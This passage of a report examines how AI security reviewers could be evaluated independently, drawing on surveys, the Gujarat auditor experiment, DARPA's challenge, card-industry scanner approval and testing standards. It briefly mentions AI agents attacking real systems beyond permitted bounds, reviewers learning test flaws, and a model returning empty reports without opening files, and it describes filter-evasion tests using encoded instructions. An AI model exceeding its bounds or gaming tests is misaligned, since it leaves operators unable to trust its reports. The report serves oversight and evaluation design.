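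He also estimates that validating a Xint finding usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, whereas Contrast assumed 30. At Contrast's hourly rate, Xint's estimate puts *C* at $18 to $24 instead of $36, which lowers the reporting threshold by a third to a half. Each figure suits the company that published it. Both may be right, since Xint supplies the conditions that trigger each flaw, but an operator would do better to time its own engineers.

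A commercial motive is a reason to look for what the source could have left out, and to give more weight to statements that hurt the source's own case. Two examples are Leano's remark about severities and Anthropic's warning that its unreviewed reports may contain false positives. A commercial motive isn't a reason to dismiss a claim, because that would rule out all the evidence on AI reviewers.

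### The Cobalt survey

In June 2026 several publications reported that security professionals had lost trust in AI testing. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) gave the most quoted figure, a fall from 29% to 9% in a year. Cobalt surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners for the latest figure, and a similar number in 2025.

The sample of 455 is large enough that chance can't plausibly explain a 20-point fall, although a change in who answered could. Nine percent of the sample is about 41 people, and the margin of error gives a range of roughly 7% to 12%.

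The accounts differ on what the 9% measures. Muncaster's article treats it as the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing, while OODA Loop's *AI Decline?* (2026) describes it as the share willing to do so. Fadilpašić's *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (2026) presents it as a measure of trust. Cobalt itself writes that full automation "as a preferred approach" dropped 20 points. Trust and preference are different measures, because a person can trust a tool and still prefer to have a colleague check its work.

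The other answers support Cobalt's wording. Bright Defense reports that 47% preferred a hybrid of automation and human expertise, and that 44% favoured automation for lower-risk environments. With the 9%, these add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that respondents chose one of three options. If so, everyone who answered favoured some use of automation. (Muncaster gives 47% for the low-risk option as well, probably by mistake, since the total would then be 103%.)

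Cobalt's other headline figure is that 78% of respondents had known automated tools to miss critical vulnerabilities. Bright Defense at one point calls this a "miss rate", but the figure is the share of people who have seen at least one miss. A tool that found 99% of flaws would have a 78% chance of missing at least one of the first 151. The question was also about automated scanning tools in general. Andrew Obadiaru, Cobalt's security chief, predicted that unguided "Mythos-class tools" would produce even more errors than "the automated scanners we have today", so he too distinguished the new AI reviewers from the scanners in use. Muncaster quotes no measurements to support the prediction.

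Cobalt sells penetration tests performed by a network of about 500 people, so it benefits if customers believe that automation needs human help. On 23 July, four weeks after publishing the survey, Cobalt (2026) announced Autonomous Pentest, in which an AI engine does much of the work under the direction of human testers. Help Net Security's *Cobalt pairs AI scanning with expert validation between scheduled pentests* (2026) describes another product, which adds continuous AI scanning with human validation. Both products combine AI with human work, which is what the survey found customers wanted.

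A competitor's survey, Synack's *95% of Enterprises Prioritize Pentesting* (2026), has a very different headline figure: 87% of 200 American security leaders trust agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Synack sells penetration testing by AI agents with human oversight, which 64% of respondents preferred. The research firm Omdia did the study. Cobalt's July announcement also cites Omdia research, which found that 94% see the importance of keeping humans in the loop. The 9% and the 87% are compatible, because the 9% is about using AI alone and the 87% is about AI that most respondents expected people to supervise.

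Cobalt's other surveys have a worse version of the same weakness. In Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026), 58% of testers ranked penetration testing as a service, which Cobalt sells, as the best way to find complex flaws. Only 1% thought AI-only scanning was effective at finding high-impact flaws. All 198 respondents belonged to Cobalt's network of testers. Half of them also did other kinds of testing work, and Cobalt presents this as a safeguard against favouritism, but they were still judging a service that provides some of their income.

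A later survey that Cobalt published with Omdia in November found that 98% of penetration testers used AI at least a little. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026) reports that only 2% were comfortable letting it extend a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. Their caution is understandable, since AI agents have attacked real systems during tests, but it has little to do with how many flaws an AI reviewer finds.

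Surveys by companies in other lines of business also report problems. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey by the tool vendor Pentest-Tools.com, found that 88% of practitioners who had used AI to generate findings had encountered some that needed significant manual validation. For most of them, this was true of 5% to 25% of findings. A survey by the training company SANS, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, found that 63% of practitioners had seen significant AI shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% in 2025. But active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so practitioners also had more chances to see it fail.

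These surveys are reasonable evidence that most professionals want a person involved, but none of them measures recall or precision. SecPRBench gives a much better idea of what AI reviewers miss.

### When one firm writes, reviews and repairs the code

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell models that write code and tools that look for flaws in it and repair those they find. According to CSIS, Claude Code Security (then the product's name) also verified its findings in several stages and rated its confidence in each finding. Cobalt's *Where Claude's Security Scanning Falls Short (and Why That's Okay)* compares this to an AI checking "its own homework", but adds that the check works very well when it works.

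A firm that sells both a code-writing model and a security reviewer has conflicting financial incentives. If the reviewer reports many flaws in the model's code, the reviewer looks good but the model looks bad. The firm may also earn more from reviews and repairs if the original code is poor. An outsider therefore can't predict from the business model alone whether the reviewer will be too lenient or too severe. An operator could test for either bias by giving the reviewer code from the firm's model and from a competitor's, with comparable flaws and nothing to show which model wrote it.

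The firm's interest is clearer once it has sold a repair, because it then gains if its own check concludes that the repair worked. That conclusion is a claim that the flaw is gone, and claims of absence are the hardest for the customer to verify. SRLabs, a security consultancy, warns that a company ends up with a "self-referential" system if it has AI write its code and then treats the findings of AI security tools as decisions.

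There is a serious case for letting a developer review the code its own model writes. The developer knows the model better than anyone and has its training records. If the reviewer keeps finding the same mistake in the model's code, the developer can train the next model not to make it, which an outside reviewer can't do. A customer with a single supplier also knows whom to blame. Above all, the developer has a reputation to protect, and a major breach in code it had written, reviewed and repaired would be very expensive.

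Knowing the system well makes a reviewer more competent, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Concern for reputation can counteract that conflict, but only for errors that customers notice and can trace to the supplier, so it should discourage false alarms more than missed flaws. The effect also depends on whose approval the supplier needs. If the buyer mainly wants a clean report, a reputation for finding few problems helps the supplier win work.

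### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this point, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent the results to the regulator.

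The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking the measurements would have cost more than that at most factories, and some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

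The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
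- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

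Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings within the legal limit, but back-checks found only 56%. The gap was especially clear for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while back-checks found only 19% there. Auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit, while back-checks found 59%. The back-checks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit if factories had really been adjusting their emissions to stay within the law.

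Under the new system, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result, and these firms could have reported more accurately under the old system too.

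Factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors working under it still reported 39% of factories just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

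The analogy with AI review is closest when an operator buys a review to satisfy someone else, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator. Like the factories, the operator then chooses and pays the assessor and prefers a clean result. The analogy is weaker when an operator buys a review to fix its own code, because false reassurance hurts the operator. It is weaker still for developers' discovery counts, because developers have an incentive to report too much.

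Back-checks only partly carry over to AI security review. An engineer can repeat a reported proof of concept, much as the colleges repeated a pollution reading, but a clean report contains no finding to repeat. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires the assessor secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the assessor reports the change. For an AI reviewer, this means planting flaws at random in the code it examines. An operator could then pay the vendor according to the share of planted flaws the reviewer finds, which would give the vendor a reason to reduce missed flaws as well as false alarms.

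### Credit ratings and product tests

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of bundled debts. Its surveillance team judged more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

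Neither study assigned payment at random, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to auditors who skip their measurements. If the result of the comparison within one agency also applies to AI developers, the figures a developer's own testers use internally may be more reliable than those its marketing department publishes.

The analogy to credit ratings is limited because anyone can check a rating once the borrower repays or defaults, but there is no set date for finding out about most missed security flaws.

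Security vendors have sometimes fought the companies that test their products. NSS Labs, a testing company, planned to publish results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software in February 2017. CrowdStrike sued to stop it, arguing that NSS had obtained the software improperly and broken its licence terms. A judge refused to block publication. When the companies settled in 2019, NSS retracted the result and acknowledged that it had not configured the product properly. NSS closed in 2020. CrowdStrike had an interest in suppressing a bad result, but it was also right that the test was flawed.

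Vendors can also decline to be tested. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which imitate known attackers and record what each participating product detects. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did not take part in the 2025 round, saying they wanted to put their resources into their own products and customers. That may well be true, since preparing for such a test takes a lot of engineers' time. But when participation is voluntary, vendors that expect to do badly have the most reason to decline, so the published results will make the market look better than it is.

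The developer of a generally available AI model can't opt out of testing in this sense, because anyone with an account can test the model. The developer of a restricted model could refuse the tester access, so it wouldn't need to sue or withdraw.

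## Who could evaluate AI reviewers independently

An outside evaluation needs someone to pay for it, enough access to run the AI reviewer, a measurement that helps operators decide how much to rely on the reviewer, and some consequence if the result is bad. Several kinds of evaluator already exist for AI reviewers or older security tools, but each has only some of these things.

### Operators testing on their own past flaws

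An operator can test a reviewer on flaws the operator has already fixed, as Airbnb did. The operator pays for the test, so the supplier has little influence over the result. The operator can run the exact product it uses on its own code and measure recall on the kinds of flaws that code has. If the reviewer does badly, the operator can change the instructions or buy another product.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri built their method on records that many security teams already keep, which link a ticket for each confirmed flaw to the code change that fixed it. Tracing a flaw back to the change that introduced it took more work, because a language model proposed candidates and a person had to confirm each one.

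The operator also has to choose the mix of flaws. Authorisation flaws dominated Airbnb's records because of how people had found and reported them, so the researchers sampled those flaws separately from the rest. They acknowledge that the mix partly reflects their judgement. This choice can change the result substantially. A reviewer that finds 70% of authorisation flaws and 40% of others has a recall of 61% if authorisation flaws make up 70% of the test, and 49% if they make up 30%.

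Most such tests help only the company that runs them. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri write that organisations have tried this in isolation because they can't share their vulnerability data, and that the method is lost when the team moves on. But Airbnb published its recall figures without its code, and others could do the same. If ten companies each tested a reviewer on 40 flaws by the same procedure, a pooled recall of 52.5% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 for one company. Readers would have to trust that all ten had applied the same scoring rule.

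Small operators can't do this. A local water company is unlikely to have 40 confirmed flaws on file, or an engineer with time to trace them. An operator that bought a review mainly to satisfy its customers also has little reason to publish what the reviewer missed.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year public competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in real projects, so they had a ground truth that competitors couldn't look up. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that came second, explains that teams earned points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, with further rewards for speed and accuracy. The rules barred people from helping the systems during the contest.

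According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA had first announced a total of 70, which put measured recall at 77%. The organisers corrected the total after reviewing their own records, which raised measured recall by nine points although the systems had found nothing more. DARPA also says the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but they patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they identified.

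The 86% figure combines the results of all seven teams, counting a flaw as found if any team found it. An operator who installs one of the systems should expect a lower rate. In SecPRBench, eight models together found 91% of the flaws, but the best single model found 78%.

DARPA compares the 86% with 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. The systems had surely improved, but the test had changed too. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists five code repositories in the semifinal and 28 in the final.

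The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The maintainers discovered and patched one of them in parallel. An evaluator who counted every finding that didn't match a planted flaw as a false alarm would have penalised the teams for finding these 18.

Public money paid for most of the contest, including $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support and each donated $350,000 in model credits. These companies had an interest in the systems doing well, although DARPA ran the contest.

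All seven teams in DARPA's competition agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA said it would publish the challenges and its records of the competition. Anyone can then rerun the same version of a system on the same flaws, which is rarely possible with a commercial AI reviewer. But later models may train on the published flaws, which would make the test unreliable for evaluating them.

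The only consequence for a team that did badly in the contest was not winning a prize. The contest also tested systems built for the competition, while operators mostly buy other products. Vendors can sell an AI reviewer to a hospital without entering it in any competition.

### Public institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models with public funding. They have skilled staff, no product to sell and, through agreements with developers, more access than most researchers get. AISI can test models with the developers' filters switched off, as it did in the simulated attacks that went beyond their permitted bounds.

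Most of their published cyber tests measure how well a model attacks. For example, CAISI's 2025 comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones included hacking exercises. Such tests are poor evidence about recall. Suppose a simulated network has 20 flaws and any one of them lets an intruder in. A model that finds only one flaw can pass the attack test with a recall of 5%, while a model that finds all 20 could fail because it can't turn any of them into a working attack.

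An institute already builds vulnerable systems for attack exercises and knows which weaknesses it put into them, so it could use these systems to measure recall. It could give the source code to an AI reviewer, ask for every flaw, and score the answer against its own list. The flaws in an attack exercise may be easier to find than those in a bank's software, so the institute would need to add harder ones, but it would have the staff and machines to do this.

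NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has experience with defensive tools. Starting in 2008, it organised a series of exercises for static analysers, programs that examine code without running it. The makers ran their own tools on a common set of programs and submitted the findings for researchers to assess. Later rounds included programs with known flaws and large collections of artificial test cases, so the researchers could see what the tools had missed. NIST didn't present the exercises as a contest or use them to name a best tool. This probably made the makers more willing to take part, but it also meant they lost nothing by doing badly.

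Neither AISI nor CAISI can take an AI reviewer off the market, and both depend on the goodwill of the developers they test for much of their access.

### How the card industry approves its scanners

The closest working precedent is in the payment card industry. The card brands set up the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to maintain security rules for businesses that handle card data. Those rules require businesses to show that their internet-facing systems have passed a vulnerability scan at least once every three months (PCI SSC, *ASV Resource Guide*, 2024). Only an Approved Scanning Vendor can perform the scan. A small online shop can't judge how good a scanner is, so the council has someone else test it.

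PCI SSC's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASV)* (2017) sets out most of the procedure. The assignment of laboratories in the third step comes from PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010), which the council has since replaced.

1. A scanning company applies and shows that it has relevant experience, insurance and rules against conflicts of interest. It may not scan a business that it controls or has invested in.
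2. At least two of its employees take the council's training and pass an exam.
3. The council assigns the company to an independent laboratory, which tests the scanner on a set of systems built for the purpose. The company pays the fee and doesn't get it back if the scanner fails.
4. The council adds the company and the tested scanner to a public list, from which businesses choose.
5. The scanner repeats the laboratory test every year. The yearly test also covers newly published vulnerabilities.
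6. The company reports any significant change to the scanner immediately. The council can then order a new test, which the company has to submit to within a month and pay for.
7. If the scanner hasn't passed 30 days after its yearly deadline, the company's entry on the list turns red. After 90 days the council removes it.

Several of these rules would suit AI reviewers. The vendor pays its test fee to the council, not to the laboratory, and doesn't choose which laboratory does the work. In Gujarat, assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund were two of the changes that together led auditors to report more honestly. The test covers a specific product, not just the company's reputation. The sixth step deals with products that change after testing, provided the vendor admits the change.

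The 2010 guide also sensibly requires a vendor to fail a scan as inconclusive if the customer's own defences block it, even though it found nothing wrong. The same rule for AI reviewers would have disqualified the 12 empty reports that Claude Opus 4.7 returned in Airbnb's test without opening a file.

The scheme has serious limits, even for conventional scanners, and the biggest is secrecy. Under the 2017 agreement, test results are the council's confidential information, and the laboratories work "without technical disclosure to" the council itself. A shop can see that a scanner is on the list, but not whether it found nearly everything in the laboratory or only just passed. The shop therefore has no error rate to use in calculating how far to trust a clean report.

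A company whose entry has turned red can also normally keep scanning until the council removes it, up to 90 days after the deadline. Businesses need a scan every three months, so one could get its required pass from a company that is overdue on its own test. The council's website, PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendors*, advises customers to check the list regularly and warns that approval is not an endorsement.

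The laboratory is more independent of the vendor than the vendor is of its customers. A business chooses its scanning vendor, usually pays it, and decides which systems are in scope. The 2010 guide limits the harm by letting only the vendor's authorised employees change the scanner's settings or edit its reports. But vendors also need satisfactory customer feedback to requalify each year, which helps expose careless vendors but gives every vendor a reason not to annoy customers who want to pass.

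AI reviewers pose two further difficulties. A conventional scanner looks mainly for known vulnerabilities, so a laboratory can set up machines that have them and reuse those machines with a few additions each year. An AI reviewer searches for uncatalogued flaws, and it may have learned the flaws in any public test, so the laboratory would need a steady supply of new flaws.

"Significant change" would also need a different definition. Under the 2010 guide, a vendor could add checks for new vulnerabilities without a retest, because each addition did not affect the rest of the scanner. Replacing the model inside an AI reviewer can change its behaviour on every kind of flaw at once, and suppliers do this several times a year. A rule that exempted updates as routine maintenance would exempt these model replacements, which are the most important changes to retest.

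### Standards for testing security products

The antivirus industry took a different approach and set standards for the testers. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) publishes a protocol for fair testing. A laboratory that follows it announces its plan in advance, so vendors can object to the method before they know the results.

In 2026 the testing company SecureIQLab applied the protocol to products that protect AI applications. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) covers filters that sit between users and a language model and try to block malicious instructions, leaks of personal data and similar attacks. In one of the test's 32 scenarios, the tester disguises an instruction through translation or unusual encoding. In another, the tester sends requests so large that they exhaust the system's computing power.

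These products aren't AI reviewers, and their scores don't measure the ability to find flaws in code. The test plan is still relevant because it covers both attacks that the filter misses and legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. It also lets vendors review and dispute results before the final report. That might have prevented part of the quarrel between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike, in which NSS Labs later admitted that it had configured CrowdStrike's product badly.

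SecureIQLab says that no vendor commissioned the test. But its plan lets vendors opt out, so the published results may make the market look better than it is, as MITRE's may have.

The timetable would be a problem for AI reviewers. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists notification on 23 March, the start on 4 April and publication on 20 July. An AI reviewer tested on that schedule could easily be running on a different model by the time operators read the result.

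AMTSO's standard can make a test more open and orderly, but a laboratory could follow it carefully and still choose attacks that are too easy. SecureIQLab states that it alone is responsible for the plan's content. A similar standard for AI reviewers would need rules about where the test flaws come from and what counts as finding one.

### What laws and pledges cover

Laws could impose the consequences that voluntary tests lack. But the laws that mention audits or security testing mostly address whether a developer controls dangerous models or whether a product is itself secure. An operator can't learn from either kind of assessment how many flaws an AI reviewer misses.

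The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test their security regularly and fix flaws that come to light. A browser maker might use an AI reviewer to help meet these duties, but they apply to the browser. If the reviewer is itself sold as a product, the assessment covers how well it resists attack, so it could pass while missing half the flaws in its customers' code.

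The Act indirectly gives manufacturers a reason to buy a reviewer that works, because they remain responsible for their products and a clean report doesn't fix a flaw that the reviewer missed. The word "known" in the Act slightly weakens this incentive, since a company that searches less thoroughly will know of fewer flaws. The duty to test regularly is partly meant to prevent this.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating error rates. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and the high-risk category includes safety components of water, gas and electricity supply. However, the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a tool that only reviews a water company's code for security flaws would not normally count as a safety component. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models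 concern the risks a model creates, including attacks and theft of the model.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. These bodies would have assessed whether developers were managing serious risks, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. A register could help an operator avoid a disreputable tester, but not decide what the tester should measure.

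On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable. It deals with how the companies govern themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedures without testing its AI reviewer on a known flaw.

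Third-party evaluators embedded at an AI developer would be well placed to compare its published true-positive rate with all the findings behind it, if they could see internal records. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Amodei proposed the idea as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so the evaluators will probably focus on the developer's models and conduct. Someone would have to ask them to check the true-positive rate, and they would need permission to publish the result.

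### The case for a separate body

The table compares the arrangements on the four questions.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | What it measures | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own test | The operator | The product as deployed | Recall on past flaws | The operator changes or drops the product |
| DARPA's competition | Mostly the government | Complete systems | Finding, proving and patching planted flaws | No prize |
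| Public institutes | The government | Models, sometimes without filters | Mostly attacking skill | Nothing automatic |
| Card-industry approval | The scanning vendor | The scanner, in a laboratory | Performance on test systems, kept confidential | Removal from the list |
| SecureIQLab's test | No vendor commissioned it | Products whose vendors don't opt out | Missed attacks and false alarms | A poor published result |
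| Laws and pledges | Mostly the developer or manufacturer | Depends on the law or pledge | Safety practices or product security | Penalties under a law, little under a pledge |

Operators can measure what matters, but they usually do so privately and on few cases. The payment card industry can remove a bad scanner from the market but keeps the results secret. An operator choosing an AI reviewer needs published error rates from an evaluator that can also penalize failure, and none of these arrangements provides both.

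When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that a new, independent third-party body bringing together private and public organisations "might be the ideal home" for continued work on large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It also invited other AI companies to help set standards, and said its recommendations might cover standards for regulated industries, among other subjects.

This suggestion is about who should run such projects, not who should test the AI reviewers they use. A body that ran the next Glasswing would choose models, search critical software and announce what it had found, so it would have the same reason as Anthropic to prefer large counts of discoveries. Two separate institutions would be safer, but if one did both jobs, its testing arm would need its own budget and the right to publish without the other arm's approval.

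An independent test could be expensive, but suppliers could share the cost. According to DARPA's presentation, computing and models for the final cost $359,000 in total, or about $51,000 per team, on top of the prizes and the organisers' two years of work. Preparing the flaws and judging the results probably cost far more than running the systems. Once a laboratory has prepared a set of flaws, though, it can test many reviewers on it. If 20 suppliers share the cost, each pays a twentieth of what an operator would pay to build the same test alone. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits to Glasswing and its other participants, so the cost of a shared test wouldn't be large compared with what the industry already spends.

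The shortage of experts is a harder problem. The people best able to judge a subtle flaw in a browser or an operating system are often maintainers already overwhelmed with reports. Others work for companies that sell AI reviewers. A new body would compete for their time and might take some of them away from fixing flaws. Good test design reduces the need for experts, because mechanical checks can settle most cases, as they did in SecPRBench. Experts will still have to judge some race conditions and logic errors. The body should pay them for that work and exclude anyone employed by a supplier under test.

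Operators and suppliers will also object that their secrets are at risk. Operators such as banks don't have to hand over their code, since the body can plant flaws in open-source projects and keep only the flaws secret. For tests on private code, the operator can run the procedure on its own machines and send back the totals. Suppliers can keep their model weights private, because measuring recall requires only access to the product. They have a weaker claim to secrecy about their error rates, which customers need in order to judge the product.

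The most serious objection to an independent testing body is that its tests would go out of date quickly. Models change within months, the flaws used in a test leak into training data, and suppliers tune their products to the test. A certificate that lasted a year, like the card industry's approval, would often apply to a product that had since changed. The body would have to tie each result to one version and keep replacing the test flaws, which makes testing a permanent expense. A poorly funded body could be worse than none, because operators would go on trusting its old results.

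### A sketch of one evaluation

Suppose a supplier sells an AI reviewer to hospitals and water companies, and an independent body tests it. The supplier pays a flat fee in advance and has no say in which laboratory does the testing.

The laboratory prepares 300 hidden flaws. Some are planted in open-source projects, and others come from operators that fixed them but never published them. Each source has its own bias, so the laboratory reports results for each separately. It also includes 300 code changes with no known flaw, so that the reviewer can't assume every change contains one.

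Before the test, the supplier names the exact version of the model, harness, instructions and filters, and promises to keep it available until the next version has been through the same test. The laboratory uses the budget and settings that ordinary customers get. It runs the reviewer three times on each change, 1,800 reviews in all, to distinguish flaws that the reviewer finds every time from those it finds by luck. At the $3.74 per review that Codex Security cost in SecPRBench, the reviews would cost about $6,700.

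The supplier hands over every finding, including those a later filter removed, along with the run logs. For recall, the laboratory gives credit only when a finding identifies the root cause of a hidden flaw. For precision, it draws 400 findings at random, whether or not they match a hidden flaw, and has people who don't work for the supplier decide whether each is real and how serious it is. If each verdict takes half an hour at $72 an hour, as Contrast Security assumes, the 400 verdicts would cost $14,400. An empty report counts as clean only if the logs show that the reviewer examined the relevant code.

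The body then publishes the error rates with their margins of error. If the reviewer finds 222 of the 300 flaws in one run, its recall is 74%, with a range of about 69% to 79%. The body should report recall separately for logic errors and memory errors, because a hospital's booking system and a browser have different kinds of flaws. It can't know what share of a customer's changes are flawed, so it should show how much a report with no findings lowers the chance that a change is flawed, assuming several different shares. It should also publish the results of reviewers that do badly, and list any supplier that withdraws after seeing its score as withdrawn.

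The laboratory reruns the test after every update to the model, harness or filters. It also buys an ordinary account under another name and runs unannounced checks, so it doesn't rely on the supplier to report changes. With 300 flaws, it could raise an alarm whenever a reviewer that normally finds 222 finds 209 or fewer. If the reviewer has the same independent chance of finding each flaw, about one test in twenty would raise a false alarm. The alarm would catch a drop in recall to 65% about 96% of the time, but an operator's private set of 50 flaws would catch the same drop less than 40% of the time.

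Each round, the laboratory retires a third of the flaws and replaces them. Once every affected project has a fix, it publishes the retired flaws with their proofs of concept and its verdicts, so that outsiders can check its scoring. It also compares the reviewer's recall on the new flaws with its recall on flaws used in earlier rounds. If the reviewer does much better on the old flaws and the two groups are equally hard, it has probably learned the test, and the body should publish only the result on the new flaws.
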